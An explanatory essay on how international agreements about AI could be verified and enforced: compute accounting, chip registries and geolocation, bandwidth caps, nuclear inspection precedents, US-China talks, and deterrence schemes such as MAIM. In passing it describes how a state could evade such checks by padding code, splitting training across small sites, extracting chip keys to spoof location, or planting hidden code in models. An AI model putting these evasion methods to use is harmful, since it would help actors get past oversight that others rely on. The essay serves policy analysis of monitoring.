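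The result is just as sensitive to the estimate of utilization. If utilization is 38% instead of 40%, the missing amount in the original calculation falls to 9.5 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold, and at 26% nothing is missing.

Inspectors could instead count chip-hours and assume that the state did its declared work efficiently. The cluster had 21.6 million chip-hours available. At 40% utilization the declared model needed 13.9 million, which leaves 7.7 million unexplained. The state then gains nothing by exaggerating how much work it repeated, but an honest developer with poor software would appear to be cheating. A developer that ran at the 11% utilization reported for xAI would seem to have hidden almost three quarters of its chip-hours. Inspectors could teach such a developer to use its chips more efficiently, but they would be helping a rival.

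Inspectors can also compare power draw over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. A mismatch might reveal a second job, but it isn't clear how easily a cheater could fake the expected pattern.

A state could also hide computation by declaring the same job twice, padding its code with useless calculations that it never ran, or claiming that its chips were simulating the weather. Inspectors can search for duplicates, examine the code and re-run parts of a simulation. They would also have good reason to doubt an AI company that claimed to have spent a billion dollars on weather simulations.

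Larger clusters make these checks harder. At 40% of their eight-bit peak, the chips at Colossus 2 could perform about 6.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. A 1% error in accounting for those operations would be 6.8 × 10²⁵, nearly seven times the European threshold of 10²⁵. Accounting from outside the chip can therefore show that such a site didn't secretly train a second model as large as it could manage, but it can't rule out one trained with just over 10²⁵ operations. The problem will get worse as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

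### Finding chips that nobody declared

Accounting for a known cluster achieves little if the state has another one elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because few companies make advanced chips, while data centers can be hard to recognize. Each chip would enter a registry when it left the factory and remain subject to random inspection until its owner destroyed it. The registry would need identifiers that are harder to forge than printed serial numbers, which smugglers have already copied to fool inspectors. It would also have to cover the millions of chips already sold. Inspectors could locate many of these now, but a state that had obtained chips secretly would have no reason to reveal them.

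A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers whose location is known. A signal in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, the signal had at most one millisecond to travel each way, so the chip is within 200 kilometers of the server. The owner can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster. However, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and if the owner extracts that key, a computer in Singapore can answer for a chip in another country.

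Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a state could divide a secret project among data centers that each look too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that inspectors might still have to watch. They particularly favor limiting how fast data can enter and leave a group of, for example, 128 chips. Answering customers' questions needs very little bandwidth, since 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each come to 0.4 megabytes a second. In training, the groups would normally have to exchange updates for every parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each would require 200 gigabytes per exchange, which would take more than two days at one megabyte a second. Inspectors would need to visit the site but wouldn't need to see any code. A cheating state could use training methods that exchange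 less data, so the limit would have to be low enough to leave a safety margin.

The other way to find a hidden cluster is through the people who work on it, and there may be many of them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees should regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, so that nobody attracts suspicion by going. Each employee could privately check the state's declarations against what they know. Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new technology and could start soon. But their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and the Soviet germ weapons program shows that a state can keep a very large number of people quiet. A secret project may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

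### How nuclear inspectors count

The first American and Soviet agreements to limit nuclear missiles, signed in 1972, relied on "national technical means", which meant each side's own satellites and sensors. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them. This worked because the agreements limited launchers, which are large and stay in one place. Satellites couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried.

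Later treaties added data exchanges and visits. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia told each other twice a year how many missiles and bombers they had and where. Each missile had its own identifying number. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year, and at a missile base they chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads, so the inspectors learned the number but not the design. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

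Satellites can find a declared data center, as they can a missile, but they can't see what is inside either one. Inspectors could count the center's chips much as they counted warheads. But the count wouldn't show how the chips are used between visits, whereas a warhead count stays valid for some time.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material doesn't go into weapons, has a similar problem with plants that run all year. It installs cameras that reveal any tampering, and its inspectors check the recordings on site while the owner watches. The agency also compares a plant's design with the building during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues borrow all these practices for data centers. They also point out that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than through its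 own work, which suggests that inspections would supplement spying on AI projects rather than replace it.

The IAEA's accounts have gaps too. Its inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant processes eight tonnes a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. Accounting alone can't reliably show that a bomb's worth is missing, so inspectors also use cameras, seals and frequent visits. Compute accounting at the largest clusters probably has the same limit and needs other checks too.

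### When inspection reveals too much

Nuclear inspections are an exception. States usually fail to agree on limits to their weapons, even though an arms race costs both sides money. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) argues that this is because inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help the other side attack. If one state needs more access than the other can safely allow, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would have kept it. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the Cold War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in Iraq after 1991.

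Inspectors might learn the locations of AI data centers, which a rival could attack, or the contents of the computers, which it could steal. The locations seem less sensitive, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and Epoch AI already publishes the addresses of many large AI data centers. The contents are much more sensitive because, unlike a missile, a model can be stolen by a visitor who copies its parameters.

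However, the inspector's computers need those parameters, along with the data and code, to re-run pieces of training. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that both sides secure. The inspector supplies the chips and guards them against tampering. The host controls the room around them, searches people as they leave and blocks radio signals, so that only an agreed amount of information can get out. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each contains 8 × 10¹² bits, while the answer "compliant" or "not compliant" is a single bit, so the inspector couldn't steal a model through a thousand such answers. A hidden transmitter in the inspector's equipment would be a more realistic danger, so the host would want to take apart some of the devices at random.

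Some chips already have a security feature, Confidential Computing, that should let two parties run an agreed program on secret data without either seeing the other's data. AISI used it to run confidential safety tests in a trial with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. The trial provided useful experience, but AISI and Anthropic were cooperating, whereas hostile governments would each have to assume the other was looking for flaws in the chips.

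Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about starting soon, because inspectors with more physical access could do without much of the missing technology. They could count chips, install cameras and look at the code. But a state worried about its secrets will refuse that extra access. The technology therefore matters most between rivals such as the United States and China, and less between allies, who can safely show each other more.

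### What the United States and China have discussed

The United States and China have discussed AI several times since 2024, but apparently not verification. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland where the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the American national security advisor at the time of the meeting, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap." In November 2024, the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

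The United States and China resumed formal talks on AI in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said the talks were part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House did not specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted.

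In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. A state could check some of these warnings against its own evidence. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese website, for example, the site's owner would have records of the attack. But neither side could tell whether the other was hiding an accident in its own laboratories.

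US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is the closest the talks have publicly come to verification. Shared test methods could later help inspectors agree on what to measure, but exchanging them would not by itself let either country test the other's models.

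Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This promise would be especially hard to verify, because chip counts and power readings don't show whether an officer approved an attack. An inspector would have to study command procedures and military software, which are among a state's best-guarded secrets. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

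Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Baker and colleagues argue that if inspectors could verify how buyers use exported chips, the United States could allow civilian uses instead of banning exports to whole countries.

According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials quoted in July said the talks could also give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If Chinese officials expect this too, they have a reason to disclose as little as possible, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies even before anyone has proposed an inspection.

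## Deterrence when a rival's AI progress is only partly visible

A state can display its AI resources to make a rival hesitate to challenge it. It can also watch the rival's resources to decide whether a project there is dangerous enough to threaten. These uses conflict, because a cluster that one state builds to look strong may persuade another to sabotage it.

### What a state can show

A data center stays useful after a rival has seen it, so a state gives up little by displaying one. But a data center is not much of a threat by itself, because the rival has to imagine what the models inside might do.

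A cyber tool is a more specific threat, but revealing it lets the rival repair the flaw it exploits. A state could instead show that it is good at finding flaws without revealing the ones it plans to use. Anthropic has published flaws in widely used software, which shows how this might work. A government that did the same with software its rival doesn't rely on would give up little. The rival would learn that its own systems probably have weaknesses but not where they are, though it might start looking for them.

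The owner of a perishable tool also has a reason to use it early. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) describes war games in which military officers, officials and academics played through a tense crisis. Many players who had a way into their opponent's nuclear command systems used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. These figures alone don't show that the exploit caused the attacks, because some groups might have launched anyway.

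Armed forces can parade an AI weapon that is already in service, such as a drone, but not the software that guides it. Schwartz and Horowitz study an extreme case, a system that lets a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since carrying it out could be suicidal. A leader who handed the decision to a computer would make the threat more believable, because the computer would launch even if doing so were irrational. The Soviet Union partly automated the decision with a system called Perimeter. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

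To test the idea, Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a version in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read a second version in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear strike, and either kept the final decision himself or gave it to an AI system. Participants found the explicit threats more believable than the vague one and were less willing to defy Putin after reading them. All three samples provided some evidence that automation strengthened the threat, but the results were inconsistent. The public also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, while the members of Parliament did not.

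In the automated version, respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have to find this out, and a launch system looks the same from outside whether a person or a computer controls it. The experiment therefore shows how people might respond to an automated threat once they are sure it is real.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

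The best-known proposal for the other use of visible resources, deciding when to threaten a rival's project, comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It concerns superintelligence, by which they mean AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their argument has roughly five steps:

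1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of one could destroy everybody.
2. Governments will therefore see a rival's project to build one as a threat to their survival.
3. They will find out about the project, and how far it has got, before it succeeds. (This step depends on observation.)
4. They will then sabotage it, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, if necessary, with missiles.
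5. Each state expects this, so none of them races for superintelligence.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), governments threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished, so they have to judge how dangerous an incomplete project is. Nuclear deterrence doesn't require this judgment, because governments threaten to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on spies to track a rival's AI progress. They write that at most AI companies a spy would need only an unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, a workplace chat program. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. AI systems might eventually conduct these inspections and report only whether a site complied.

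Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough probabilities on a version of the argument in which China tries to stop an American project. He thinks it about 70% likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI development by at least six months, and another 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, so the whole chain is unlikely even though he considers each step likely. These are one researcher's guesses, and the steps are not fully independent, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation.

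### Progress that no satellite sees

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, computing capacity and data centers are unreliable guides to how close a state is to superintelligence. New algorithms, new model designs and ways to learn more from the same data could matter just as much, and satellites can't detect them. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it in time.

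Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, but it supports only part of his case. DeepSeek had published its account of V3, the model R1 was built on, a month earlier, and officials could have learned much from it. A state that feared sabotage wouldn't publish anything, and Arnold warns that it might spread false reports that it had fallen behind.

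One rival may also be able to see more of the other's progress. Arnold thinks China can spy on American AI companies more easily than the US can spy on Chinese ones, because security at American companies is lax, while Chinese companies are close to a government that watches its population and hunts for spies with few restrictions. If he is right, MAIM would deter the US from racing more reliably than it would deter China. Delaney notes that people who favor MAIM should not want developers to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals would then be unable to see what they were doing. But a rival that can read a company's messages may also be able to steal its models, and the company can't easily tell whether a spy is there to monitor its progress or to steal its work.

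Another objection is that the trigger for sabotage under MAIM isn't clear enough. Hendrycks has proposed a threshold he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that developers will automate their research gradually, so there may be no clear point when they cross the threshold. By the time they clearly have, it may be too late to stop them. A ban on building AI researchers would also be hard to define, because a model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research. Developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows less than they do.

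MIRI also finds the argument about inspections circular. States are supposed to win access to each other's data centers by threatening sabotage, but they need that access to know when to carry out the threat.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, cites projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. It also argues that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

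That example addresses the complaint about vague thresholds well but does little to address the one about observation, because everybody would notice if the American grid failed, whereas a recursion could run for weeks in a building that looked unchanged.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. This seems right, because governments that feared a rival's project would be tempted to sabotage it even if nobody had proposed MAIM. The critics' objections are therefore stronger against the claim that MAIM would be stable than against the claim that states would try something like it.

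MIRI would prefer an earlier threshold, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Outsiders can observe these much better than research, so violations would be easier to detect. But a threshold this early would also cover data centers used only to answer customers' questions. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### How often an alarm would be false

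Suppose a government watches 100 rival projects, 10 of which are close to a dangerous threshold. An indicator, such as a sudden large purchase of chips, appears in 80% of the dangerous projects and 20% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the threshold | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not close | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Only 8 of the 26 projects that set off the alarm (31%) are dangerous. The indicator is right about most projects, but harmless ones are so much more common that they still cause most of the alarms. Arnold describes how American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is in fact preparing a national cloud computing service.

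Even if the indicator appeared in all 10 dangerous projects, the probability that an alarm signals danger would rise only from 31% to 36%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 20% to 5% would raise it from 31% to 64%. Analysts should therefore look for evidence that harmless projects rarely produce, which excludes chips and electricity because harmless projects use them too.

A second, independent indicator with the same error rates, perhaps a report from someone who works at the site, would also raise the chance to 64% if both indicators were positive.

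How sure a government should be before it attacks depends on the stakes. If *p* is the chance that the project is dangerous, *B* the benefit of stopping a dangerous project and *C* the cost of attacking a harmless one, an attack is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

After an alarm, when *p* is 31%, *B* has to be more than 2.25 times *C* to justify an attack. A government that believes *B* is ten times *C*, a modest ratio if it fears for its survival, should attack whenever *p* is above 9%. Since 10% of all projects are dangerous, this government would attack a project it knew nothing about. It would refrain only if it had monitored the project and received no alarm, which lowers the chance of danger to 2.7%. A rival could therefore protect a harmless project by making it easy to inspect, which is one of the better arguments for the transparency that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

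Smaller responses need less certainty because they do less harm if the alarm is false. A 31% chance may justify more spying or a demand for an explanation, but not a missile strike. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real share of dangerous projects. A government that started with too high an estimate of that share would probably see danger in ambiguous evidence, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap.

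### Whether sabotage would stop a project

The calculation also assumes that an attack succeeds. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project but not end it. Developers monitor training closely and can restore an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack can only delay the project, *B* might be only twice *C*. The government should then attack only if *p* is above 33%, so an alarm that puts *p* at 31% would no longer be enough. Weak sabotage would make mistaken attacks less likely but do less to discourage the rival from racing.

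MIRI's essay also draws on two tabletop exercises, which it describes as a limited sample. Players often had the United States and China covertly sabotage each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but the writer had yet to see a game in which sabotage halted AI development.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival continues its AI project, because defending the project takes resources away from research. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The digging would also be hard to hide, and other states could treat it as evidence that the owner was preparing to race.

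Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious code into an American model during training, or falsely claim that it had. The false claim would require almost no resources, but American commanders might hesitate to trust the model in a war because they would find it very hard to prove that it contained no such code.

A government might also be unwilling to bomb a rival's data centers. Delaney considers such strikes far outside current norms, though he notes that strategic thinking can change quickly. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already in conflict with the United States. A peacetime strike on American or Chinese soil would be a much larger step.

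### Proving restraint

A state that is ahead in AI may want to avoid frightening its rivals into an attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Showing them its data centers wouldn't help, because a large cluster is equally useful for peaceful and aggressive plans.

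Patell and Guest give two reasons why ordinary reassurances are weak. First, AI could make the United States so powerful that today's penalties would no longer matter. Second, its intentions could change, since a different president might be in charge by then, or the same one might find the new power tempting.

Patell and Guest use a simple model to show how large the penalty for breaking a public promise of restraint would have to be to make the promise credible. Suppose, for illustration, that dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government and the penalty is 20. The government would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, then break it and gain 80 overall. The promise is credible only if the penalty is at least 100. They doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be enough, particularly as American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

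Spending money in advance doesn't solve the problem either. A costly signal works only if it is too expensive for a pretender. Both kinds of government want to avoid being attacked, but the aggressive one gains more from being believed because it expects to dominate everyone later. It would therefore pay at least as much as the restrained one, so rivals couldn't use the spending to tell them apart.

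A stronger approach is to make aggression impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. Rivals would need to verify that the known systems behaved this way and that there were no secret ones. Tracking chips could help detect secret systems but not verify how known ones behave. Even a model that refused every such request during an inspection might not be safe, since anyone with access to its parameters can cheaply retrain it to comply. The model might also help develop a successor without the restriction.

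In one of the more speculative proposals, the United States could help prove its restraint by putting many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them over the internet. If the United States attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Rivals could count these chips much as they count any others, but they would also have to know how many remained in the United States. The United States might also take the chips back by force, or be so rich by then that it could afford to lose them.

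Patell and Guest think that reassurance would be much easier if rivals were unsure whether AI could bring dominance, or whether the United States would abuse it. Some evidence of good intentions might then be enough to prevent an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja are more pessimistic. They think an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

### How officials read AI claims

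Foreign officials may see a company's achievement as a sign of its government's power. Patell and Guest quote research on the Chinese military's reaction to AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The research found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with those of the American state. A company's product launch can therefore alarm a foreign government even if the company's own government had no part in it.

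RAND, an American research organization, has run crisis games about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Girven counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers and people from industry. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario that tests how players deal with claims they can't check.

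The players advised the president in a meeting led by a simulated national security advisor. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American AI company was asking for government support because its system had crossed a performance threshold that the company said represented AGI.

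Players found they had to judge whether the technical claims were true before they could decide what to do. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would have a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage favored more aggressive measures and were ready to bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were more willing to seek an understanding with China. Players' estimates of how much time they had depended partly on how they defined AGI.

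The games suggest that officials with the same information can reach very different conclusions because they disagree about what AGI is and what it would do. They don't show what kind of evidence officials would find convincing, since the players weren't comparing satellite images with chip counts or announcements. Researchers could test this by giving each kind of evidence to a different group of officials and asking how close to AGI they thought the rival was.
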